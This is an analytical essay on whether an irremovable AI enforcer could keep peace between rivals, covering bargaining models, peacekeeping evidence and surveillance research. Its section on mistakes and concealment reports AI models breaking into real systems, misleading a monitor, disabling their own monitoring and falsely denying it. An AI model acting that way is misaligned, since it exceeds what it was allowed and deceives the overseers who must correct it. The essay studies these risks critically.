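The institution would require a solution to the alignment problem, which is how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. It would also need military and economic dominance that nobody could contest, which it might get if a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and let it defend itself. Finnveden and colleagues argue that this is feasible but do not claim that it is likely. Their argument does not apply to an enforcer that controlled one valley while armies outside it remained free to attack.

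### An AI compared with a UN force

No AI enforcer exists, so the AI column in this table describes what supporters hope one could do. The last column lists findings about human forces that would apply less well to such an AI.

| | UN force | AI enforcer | Finding that would apply less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | a host government can end the mission | no party can remove it | war soon followed the UN's departure from Egypt in 1967 |
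| Speed | patrols often arrive after an incident has begun | it could disable a weapon within seconds | peacekeepers in Africa made conflict less frequent but did not clearly reduce deaths |
| Coverage | bases, posts and patrols | sensors throughout the area | places in Liberia with a base were no safer than similar places without one |
| Impartiality | troops and money come from states with their own interests | no interests of its own, if its builders succeed | Russian peacekeepers did not resist Azerbaijan's offensive in 2023 |
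| Cost | pay, housing and transport for soldiers | mainly equipment, energy and repairs | missions shrink when governments stop paying |
| Staying power | mandates that expire | no fixed end | political violence rose for a time after local troop withdrawals |

An AI enforcer that both sides had accepted could reassure them more than peacekeepers do. A government that plans to attack in two years can admit UN observers now and expel them later. It would have much more to lose by admitting an enforcer it could never remove, so agreeing to one would be stronger evidence that it wanted peace. Kemp warns that without consent, even monitoring equipment can destroy trust, because the parties may see it as spying.

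Speed helps mainly if the enforcer is the only fast-moving force. *Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt's PRIF Blog, points out that arms control tries to prevent wars by slowing decisions down and helping rivals communicate, whereas military AI speeds decisions up. Two armies with automated weapons could escalate an accident before anyone understood it. A single enforcer could instead block a reprisal in seconds, then give the local commanders days to find out what had happened.

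Sensors would still miss some movement, because hills and bad weather can hide it, and Kemp doubts that technology can watch every kilometre of a vast area. But an AI could provide some of the benefits of a demilitarized zone without emptying the land of people. Bosack cites 2003 research by Fortna, which found that such zones reduced the risk of renewed war by 90 percent. Those zones kept armies apart, and nobody knows whether keeping weapons apart would work as well while the people stayed mixed together.

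An AI enforcer's impartiality would depend on who built it and whether others believed it was impartial. At the Security Council debate, China's envoy, Fu Cong, said that AI and unmanned systems could help maintain peace, but opposed using technological advantage to violate other states' sovereignty, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). Beijing would probably see an enforcer designed in California as such a violation, even if it were programmed to treat every country alike.

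Cost is probably the least important of these differences. The UN force in Cyprus has about four soldiers per kilometre of buffer zone and costs about $318,000 per kilometre a year. At those rates, a 1,000-kilometre line in Ukraine would need about 4,200 soldiers and $318 million a year. The real figures would be higher because the line would be much more dangerous, but many governments could afford them. It would be harder to find governments willing to put their soldiers between two large armies. Sending machines instead would make that decision easier because governments would not have to explain soldiers' deaths to their families.

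None of these differences weakens the findings about how people remember a wrong. Those findings would matter more if an AI stayed indefinitely, because people would live with the unresolved dispute for longer.

### Could rivals check what the AI will do?

Rivals would be reluctant to give up their weapons to an AI that might secretly serve the other side. They could inspect its weights, the numbers learned in training that determine its behaviour, but they could not tell from the weights alone what it would do. They could train a new system together, but one side might sabotage it without the other noticing. They would also have to check the tools they used to check the AI. *Freeing Thucydides* raises all these problems and argues that rivals need only enough confidence to prefer the deal to the alternative.

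A variation on the bargaining example shows how much confidence that is. Suppose the deal gives each side 50 units, but a side gets nothing if the AI turns out to be working for its rival. The threshold depends on what each side would get without the deal:

| Alternative to the deal | Value to each side | Highest acceptable chance of betrayal |
|---|---|---|
| Devastating war | 10 | 80% |
| War with the usual costs | 40 | 20% |
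| Armed truce costing each side 5 | 45 | 10% |

If war looks certain, each side should therefore accept an AI that it has serious doubts about. But most rivals are not about to fight. Their alternative is an expensive truce, so they would need to be much more confident in the AI before accepting it. They might want even more confidence if the deal were permanent, because they could not correct a mistake.

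Finnveden and colleagues suggest two ways to gain such confidence. Developers could test the AI in many simulated crises, including some designed to make it misbehave, and might eventually be able to read its reasoning directly. Both would be harder for rivals to do jointly, since a government that showed the AI its real war plans in a test might also reveal them to its enemy. Even the monitoring data in Ukraine would need protection, because Kemp sees a real risk that one side would tamper with it.

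The rivals would also have to repeat the checks whenever the enforcer was updated, because each update would give someone another chance to change what it did. Updates would have to be frequent, since new generations of drone technology now appear within weeks rather than years, according to PRIF Blog. Even if the enforcer's goals stayed fixed for centuries, the software it used to recognize attacks would have to keep changing for it to stop new weapons.

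*Freeing Thucydides* predicts that leaders will overcome their doubts because they will already rely on AI to run their armies and economies. The same systems would negotiate the deal and explain to leaders why they should sign. That makes agreement more likely, but it doesn't make the AI more trustworthy. A leader persuaded this way would be relying on advice from the systems whose loyalty was in question.

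### Agreeing on the rules

Diplomats often reach agreement by leaving a difficult point vague. Kemp accepts that ambiguity can help with a political agreement but says that in ceasefires "ambiguity kills". An AI enforcer would make this trade-off harder, because it would have to act on the vague point the first time it came up. The two groups in the valley might both sign a ban on "aggression", but they would be less likely to sign a text that specified whether damming the stream counted as aggression.

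An agreement that doesn't mention uncrewed systems also causes trouble. Korea's 1953 armistice has no provisions for them in the demilitarized zone, so one side can argue that they are permitted because nothing forbids them, while the other calls them a violation. Bosack therefore wants the parties to write down which machines may operate, where, and for what purpose, before anyone deploys them.

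No text could cover everything that might happen over a century. *AGI and Lock-in* describes an alternative, which is to store a system that can judge new cases as its founders would have wanted. The rivals would then have to agree on a judge instead of a text, and each side would want to know how the judge would rule on the cases that side cared about most. If they tested the judge on who owns the valley, they would be negotiating the original dispute again.

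### Reaching a deal in time

An AI enforcer can solve a commitment problem between rivals only once the enforcer exists. While the rivals are building and checking it, they still cannot trust each other.

Suppose A and B share land that yields 100 units a year, and a war would leave each side 10 units a year worse off from then on. They are evenly matched today, but A is growing, and in three years it would have a 0.8 probability of winning a war. A trustworthy AI would take three years to build. If B fights now, it can expect 40 units a year. If it waits, it might keep its 50 units for three years, but A would then accept only a deal that left B with 30 or less. Compared with fighting now, waiting gives B 30 more units over the first three years but at least 10 fewer in every year after that. If B looks more than six years ahead, it does better to fight now than to wait for an AI that would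 keep the peace on worse terms.

*Freeing Thucydides* concedes that faster change makes commitment problems worse, but argues that it also puts more pressure on rivals to negotiate. A commenter replied that fear of losing could become intolerable and the situation could end "in fire". The essay also calls it plausible that one power will outgrow the others before they make any deal. There would still be a single enforcer, but nobody else would have had a say in its rules.

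nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, gives a rough sense of how seriously some people take this outcome. The pseudonymous author puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 percent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of that risk involves a head of government. The estimate combines personal guesses with a simple model built on more guesses, so it shows one person's concern rather than a measured risk.

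A leading power could try to reassure its rivals before it had an unbeatable lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States might do this if its rivals feared that American AI would soon let it threaten their survival. The paper identifies two reasons why promises might fail. A penalty for breaking a promise may look large today but trivial compared with what the country could gain once it dominated everyone else. The country's intentions may also change, because new leaders take office or because power changes the current ones.

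Public promises are therefore weak. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States benefited. Other states normally punish a broken promise in their later dealings with a country, but they might have little power to do so by then. Patell and Guest suggest, among other things, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications for how AI systems should behave. They also discuss "foreclosure guarantees", actions that would make it difficult or impossible for a country to threaten its rivals' survival. An AI that held the country's weapons under rules the country could not change would be such a guarantee.

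Patell and Guest think credible restraint would be difficult if the United States were certain to gain such power alone, but more feasible if its rivals were unsure. A rival might doubt that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, that the United States would be that country, or that it would use the advantage to destroy anyone. A modest guarantee might then be enough for the rival to prefer waiting to war. If the rival expected to catch up, the guarantee would not need to last forever. In the example with A and B, A would only have to convince B that it would still accept an equal split in three years, when the AI was ready to enforce it.

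## How could the peace fail even if the AI never leaves?

An AI that nobody can remove would never abandon a truce the way the UN force in Egypt did in 1967. But it could still enforce unfair rules, overlook serious harm or make mistakes that nobody could correct. In many of these cases, there would still be no violent deaths.

### Rules made by the strong

The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have their seats because they were on the winning side in 1945. Each can veto resolutions and block any amendment to the UN Charter that would remove its veto. Britain and France have since lost their empires, and India, the most populous country, still has no permanent seat. The groups that wrote an AI's rules could protect their own position even more firmly, because governments sometimes act without the Security Council's approval, but nobody could bypass an AI that controlled every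 weapon.

In the valley, the upstream group would have the most influence over the rules, because it holds most of the land and needs an agreement less. It would probably ask the AI to protect the current boundaries permanently. If the downstream group later tripled in size, it would have to feed its people from the same fields.

Even so, a weak group may be better off with a bad rule than with none. If the downstream group expected to lose its last farms in the next war, it would have good reason to accept a rule that permanently guaranteed those farms. Once it could defend itself, the rule would mainly protect what its neighbours had taken.

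### Harm without violence

The upstream group could also take over the rest of the valley without attacking anyone. It could fence off a spring, buy farms from families in debt, or outvote its neighbours on a joint council. If it bought 3 percent of the downstream group's remaining land every year, the downstream group would have less than half of its original land after 25 years.

Elections can do similar harm. In Derry, Northern Ireland's second city, Catholics made up about 62 percent of local voters in 1967. Unionists, whose supporters were nearly all Protestant, still held 12 of the 20 council seats, because the boundaries packed most Catholics into a single ward with eight seats. The council also controlled public housing. Anger about this helped start the civil rights marches of 1968, and three decades of violence followed. An AI that stopped only violence would have protected the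 council from riots without changing the boundaries.

The AI's designers could widen the definition of violence to include cutting people off from water, food or medicine. That would cover the fenced spring, and it would have covered the blockade of Karabakh. Debt and ward boundaries are harder to cover, because an AI that judged whether a land sale was fair or an electoral map was honest would be governing the valley, and no election could remove it. A narrow rule is easier to predict and check, but it permits more harm.

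Every police force has to decide what counts as violence. Most societies manage this tolerably well because a legislature writes the law, courts interpret it, and people who dislike it can campaign to change it. The two groups in the valley have no common legislature, and to create one they would need to agree on much of what the AI was supposed to let them leave unsettled.

### Other ways to win

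Groups that cannot fight will look for other ways to win. In Cyprus, where the ceasefire line has been quiet for decades, the Republic has recently prosecuted foreigners for developing or selling Greek Cypriot land in the north. In China, where the police watch people closely, disputes over money and property still lead to street protests. Freedom House (2026), an American organization that monitors political rights, counted more protests by small business owners there in the first half of 2026 than in any other period since 2022, and found that homeowners' protests were increasingly about the companies that manage their buildings.

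Lawsuits and boycotts are an improvement on war, since they kill nobody and may lead to a compromise. But people can also lose almost everything without any violence. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives an example. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. A small number of insiders ended up with much of the wealth.

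The AI itself would be the most valuable thing to capture. Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that capturing a world police force strong enough to be credible would become "the highest-stakes game in town." It thinks this danger could be much smaller with an AI, because rivals could design the system together and, in principle, make its motives easy to verify and its software hard to tamper with.

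People could still plant false evidence for the AI to act on. A farmer could hide a rifle in a neighbour's barn, let a sensor find it, and wait for the AI to close the neighbour's road. A group could also provoke the AI into injuring someone and use footage of the injury to win support abroad. The AI might learn to recognize such tricks, but people would keep inventing new ones.

### Mistakes and concealment

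Recent AI systems have made mistakes that would be dangerous in an enforcer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) examines cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Their instructions described a simulation, and the models tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic called this biased reasoning. It also found recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to complete a task. Anthropic's tests before release had shown no sign of misbehaviour this serious. When it later tried an automated monitor on the record of one case, the model's faulty reasoning misled the monitor.

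In October, ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) described two cases in which AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation.

Suppose the valley AI mistakes a funeral procession for a militia and blocks the road to the cemetery. A second AI that checks its decisions might find its explanation persuasive. If the valley AI also kept the valley's only records, outsiders might never hear about the mistake, and they couldn't be sure that a report of zero deaths was true.

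Nobody built these systems to keep the peace, and the companies did find and publish the failures. Anthropic also found that its newer models took harmful actions much less often in a simulated version of the worst incident, though still often enough to concern the company. Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, but a frightened soldier usually endangers only the people at one checkpoint, while a flaw in the AI could affect every place it guards on the same day. Switching the AI off to repair it might be just as dangerous.

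### Could people forget how to negotiate?

People who never have to prevent a war might lose the ability to do so, though this is a conjecture that nobody has tested under an enforcer. Lena Slachmuijlder of the peacebuilding organization Search for Common Ground makes a related argument about chatbots in a February 2026 essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame. Chatbots tend to affirm what users say and have no needs of their own, which she thinks wears down people's ability to handle disagreement. She also describes AI tools that could have the opposite effect, such as simulations for practising negotiation.

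The skills at risk in the valley would be more specialized. After 50 years under the AI, few people in either group would ever have arranged a ceasefire, calmed an armed crowd or persuaded angry followers to accept a compromise. If the AI then broke down, they would have to learn these skills during a crisis.

People can lose the habit of taking part in politics for generations, although the best evidence concerns terror. Zhukov and Talibova (2016), in *Stalin's Terror and the Long-Term Political Effects of Mass Repression*, compared local arrests under Stalin with voting in Russia between 2003 and 2012. To estimate the effect of repression, they used the layout of Soviet railways, which made it easier to repress some places than others. People in places with more arrests were less likely to vote more than half a century later. An AI that only stopped attacks would give people much less reason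 to withdraw from politics than Stalin's terror did.

People under an AI would still bargain over wages, marriages and water, unless they asked it to settle those too. Practice at negotiating also does not guarantee success. Cypriot leaders have negotiated for half a century without reaching a settlement.

### Quiet without consent

An unjust peace can also work as its designers intended, in which case it does more harm the longer it lasts. The closest existing examples are governments that use surveillance to prevent unrest.

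*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied facial recognition and unrest in China. Local police bought more of the technology after unrest, so comparing places with and without it would not reveal its effect. The study instead used weather, because some conditions, such as the absence of thunderstorms, make unrest more likely for reasons unrelated to the police. It tested whether such weather raised unrest less in places where the police already had more facial recognition.

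When the police had one standard deviation more facial recognition technology, the effect of the weather on unrest fell by about a quarter. When they had also bought more high-resolution cameras, it fell by about half. Cameras alone had no such effect, and neither did AI that other government agencies had bought. The result for facial recognition alone was significant at the 5 percent level in some versions of the analysis but only at the 10 percent level in others. Beraja and colleagues caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

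Surveillance has not stopped dissent in China, either. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor 2025* counted 5,343 acts of dissent that year, 44 percent more than in 2024. *China Dissent Monitor 2026* (2026) counted 846 protests from April to June, a lower rate, but one quarter is too short to establish a trend. The monitor depends heavily on social media posts that censors try to delete, and it probably misses much of the dissent among ethnic minorities, whom the police watch most closely.

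Xinjiang, the region in north-west China where most Uyghurs live, has become much quieter and less free. Riots in its capital killed almost 200 people in 2009, and attacks in Xinjiang and elsewhere killed dozens more in 2014. From 2017 the government detained an estimated one million people or more, mostly Uyghurs, in camps. Police used checkpoints, phone searches and software that flagged people for investigation. Officials say the region has had no terrorist attack since 2017. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

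Uyghurs cannot safely say what they think, so the calm in Xinjiang is not evidence that they consent. No one can separate the effect of the software from that of the camps, either. CIVICUS Monitor, which tracks restrictions on civil society, cites an April 2026 Amnesty International report that Uyghurs and Tibetans remain under strict political and cultural control. It also reports a new "ethnic unity" law that could increase repression. The same controls reach peaceful people, and CIVICUS Monitor has reported the arrest of dozens of Tibetans for protesting against a mine.

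China's government is a party to these disputes, so it is a poor model for an impartial AI. But the valley AI would need at least as much information about people as the police in Xinjiang have, and anyone who gained control of the AI would have that information.

### How much force does it take?

As repression intensifies, rebel violence often rises before it falls. Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, examined monthly violence in 14 districts of Chechnya between 2000 and 2012, when Russia was fighting separatist rebels there. A typical district had less than one rebel attack after a month with no government operations, but 18 or 26, depending on the statistical model, after a month with 100 operations. Rebel violence fell steeply only when there were many more operations. In one model, the turning point was 187 a month, 11 times the average.

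Zhukov explains this as a contest in which civilians support whichever side is less dangerous to them. Moderate repression drives people to the rebels. Extreme repression kills or captures rebels faster than they can recruit, so helping them becomes more dangerous than helping the government, even if the government kills more innocent people. Data from 71 countries showed the same rise and fall in 60 to 96 percent of conflicts, depending on the data set and the model.

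The general pattern has more support than the exact threshold, which is doubtful because very few months were that violent. Just below 187 operations, the model predicts 297 rebel attacks in a month, although no district ever had more than 64.

Governments that knew more about their opponents needed less violence. In one of the models, those with the largest number of secret police agencies needed about half as much escalation as others to reach the turning point. Over 75 percent of governments that created new agencies after a civil war were still in power after 50 years, compared with 47 percent of the others. But governments had to keep their controls in place, because an opponent could exploit any relaxation. Zhukov describes the resulting society as "less violent, but also less free."

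An AI that could see every weapon would have better information than any secret police, so it might need hardly any violence. A partly effective AI could be worse than none if it often hurt the wrong people. This inference is uncertain because the Russian operations included shelling and mass arrests, whereas jamming a rocket launcher injures nobody.

An enforcer that can suppress almost any rebellion can also preserve an order that people are right to rebel against. In 1791 enslaved people revolted in the French colony of Saint-Domingue, and in 1804 they founded Haiti. An enforcer that arrived in 1790 and stopped every revolt would have kept about half a million people in slavery. It would also have prevented wars that killed well over 100,000 people.

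A ban on all bodily harm would probably have ended plantation slavery, because it would also have stopped the whippings that slaveholders relied on. But it would not help the downstream group, whose neighbours can keep the land without beating anyone as long as the AI goes on treating the boundary as settled.

### Letting the peace expire

An expiry date on the AI's mandate would let people escape bad rules and give them a reason to negotiate. Suppose A and B each hold 50 units of land, the mandate is about to come up for renewal, and they will fight if it lapses without a settlement. A would win with a probability of 0.8, so war is worth 70 to A and 10 to B after losses of 10 each. If there is a 25 percent chance that the mandate lapses, then without a settlement A can expect 0.75 × 50 + 0.25 × 70, or 55, and B can expect 40. Both would therefore do better with a settlement that gives A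 between 55 and 60.

| Chance that the AI lapses | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 | 50 |
| 10% | 52 | 54 |
| 25% | 55 | 60 |
| 50% | 60 | 70 |

The groups have more reason to settle as the chance of a lapse rises, but if they don't settle, the chance of a lapse is also the chance of war. The new terms reflect what each side could take by force. If A had originally driven B off its land, an expiry date would help A take more.

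Forethought also warns that, as the date approaches, each side may race to be in the strongest position, and the original deal might unravel. A scheduled review is safer because the rules stay in force unless the parties change them. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which is still in force, provided for a possible review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable Antarctica's resources would turn out to be. Forethought thinks the option of a review may have made the treaty possible.

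### Revising the shares

The groups could also agree on a formula for changing their shares while the AI stays. Lebanon had no such formula. From 1943 its Christians and Muslims divided the seats in parliament six to five, based on a 1932 census in which Christians had a narrow majority. The Muslim population then grew faster, but the government never held another census. The leaders agreed on equal shares only in 1989, after 14 years of civil war.

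A formula tied to population might have adjusted the shares earlier, and an AI could count people more reliably than a government that feared the result. But each community would have a reason to increase its population or drive the others out. A formula tied to military strength would encourage an arms race. One tied to need would be fairer, but the groups would have to agree on what people need, and the AI would have to check their incomes.

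### Appeals and protests

People could appeal to a panel chosen by both groups when the AI closed a road or seized a tractor. They would usually have to appeal afterwards, because the AI could not wait for a hearing before stopping an attack. Compensation could make up for a lost harvest but not for a death. Both groups would try to control the panel if it could overrule the AI, and people would soon stop using the panel if it could not.

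Anthropic's investigation suggests that such a panel should look at what the sensors recorded before it reads the AI's explanation. Fresh copies of a model were much more likely to recognize that the system was real when they were shown the evidence from the worst incident without the earlier reasoning.

The AI could also be required to protect strikes, boycotts and peaceful marches, even disruptive ones. The downstream group could then put some pressure on its neighbours, and outsiders would learn how angry it was before any failure of enforcement. Protection would have to include limits on surveillance, since people are less likely to march if cameras will identify them.

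These freedoms would make enforcement harder. A crowd can hide an attacker, and an AI that deleted its records of a march could not trace the attacker later. In Zhukov's data, governments generally needed more violence to suppress a rebellion in countries where people could discuss politics freely. An AI could probably handle this difficulty better than a government, because its control of weapons would not depend on silencing anyone.

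### Tying enforcement to talks

To get the groups to negotiate, it would be safer for the AI to keep stopping attacks and withhold something else, such as part of their income, than to threaten to leave. A threat to leave would give the side that expected to win a war a reason to stall. Suppose, as before, that the upstream group gets 80 units a year from the valley and the downstream group gets 20. If the AI withheld 15 percent of each group's income until they settled, they would have 68 and 17. Both would then gain from any settlement that gave the upstream group between 68 and 83 of the 100 units, including many that returned some land.

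This would recreate some of the pressure of a hurting stalemate without the killing. But ordinary families would lose income because their leaders refused to compromise, and the poorer group would suffer more from losing 3 units than the richer one would from losing 12. Someone would also have to decide whether a group that attended every meeting but rejected every proposal was really negotiating. Each group would probably blame the AI for the lost income, which could create a new grievance.

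### Dealing before the winner is known

Rivals may find it easiest to agree on fair shares before either knows which will be stronger. Forethought compares such a deal to insurance, which people have to buy before lightning strikes their house. In its example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive lead through AI. The winner would then have 10,000 units and its rival would have 1.

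Forethought assumes that each country cares about how many times richer or poorer it becomes. In those terms, rising from 1 unit to 100 is as big a gain as rising from 100 to 10,000, so the gamble is worth only as much as a certain 100 units. Both countries would be far better off with a guaranteed 5,000. A country would accept that equal split even if it had a 92 percent chance of winning everything. As the outcome becomes clearer, however, the weaker side can get less and less:

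| Weaker side's chance of winning | Least the stronger side would accept | Most the weaker side could get |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 9,900 |
| 10% | about 3,980 | about 6,020 |
| 1% | about 9,120 | about 880 |
| 0.1% | about 9,910 | about 90 |

These figures depend on how much both sides dislike risk. A government that valued 10,000 units twice as highly as 5,000 would have no reason to accept an equal split at even odds.

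An early deal also binds people before they understand what they are giving up. For deals between individuals, Forethought suggests capping the share of future resources that people can commit, perhaps at 10 percent. It also suggests letting a later AI model cancel a deal that was badly conceived from the start. A cap reduces the benefit of a good deal as well as the damage from a bad one. Letting an AI cancel deals makes every deal less certain, because the loser will always have a reason to claim that the terms were a mistake.

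A reader of Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* objected that powerful parties have often broken agreements once they could. One of Forethought's possible answers is for both countries to build together an AI-controlled force strong enough to hold them to the deal. Forethought is fairly unsure whether this would work, but more hopeful than not.

The two groups in the valley can no longer make this kind of deal about the farmland, because everyone knows who holds it. They could still agree on how to share things whose value nobody knows yet, such as unsurveyed minerals under the ridge.
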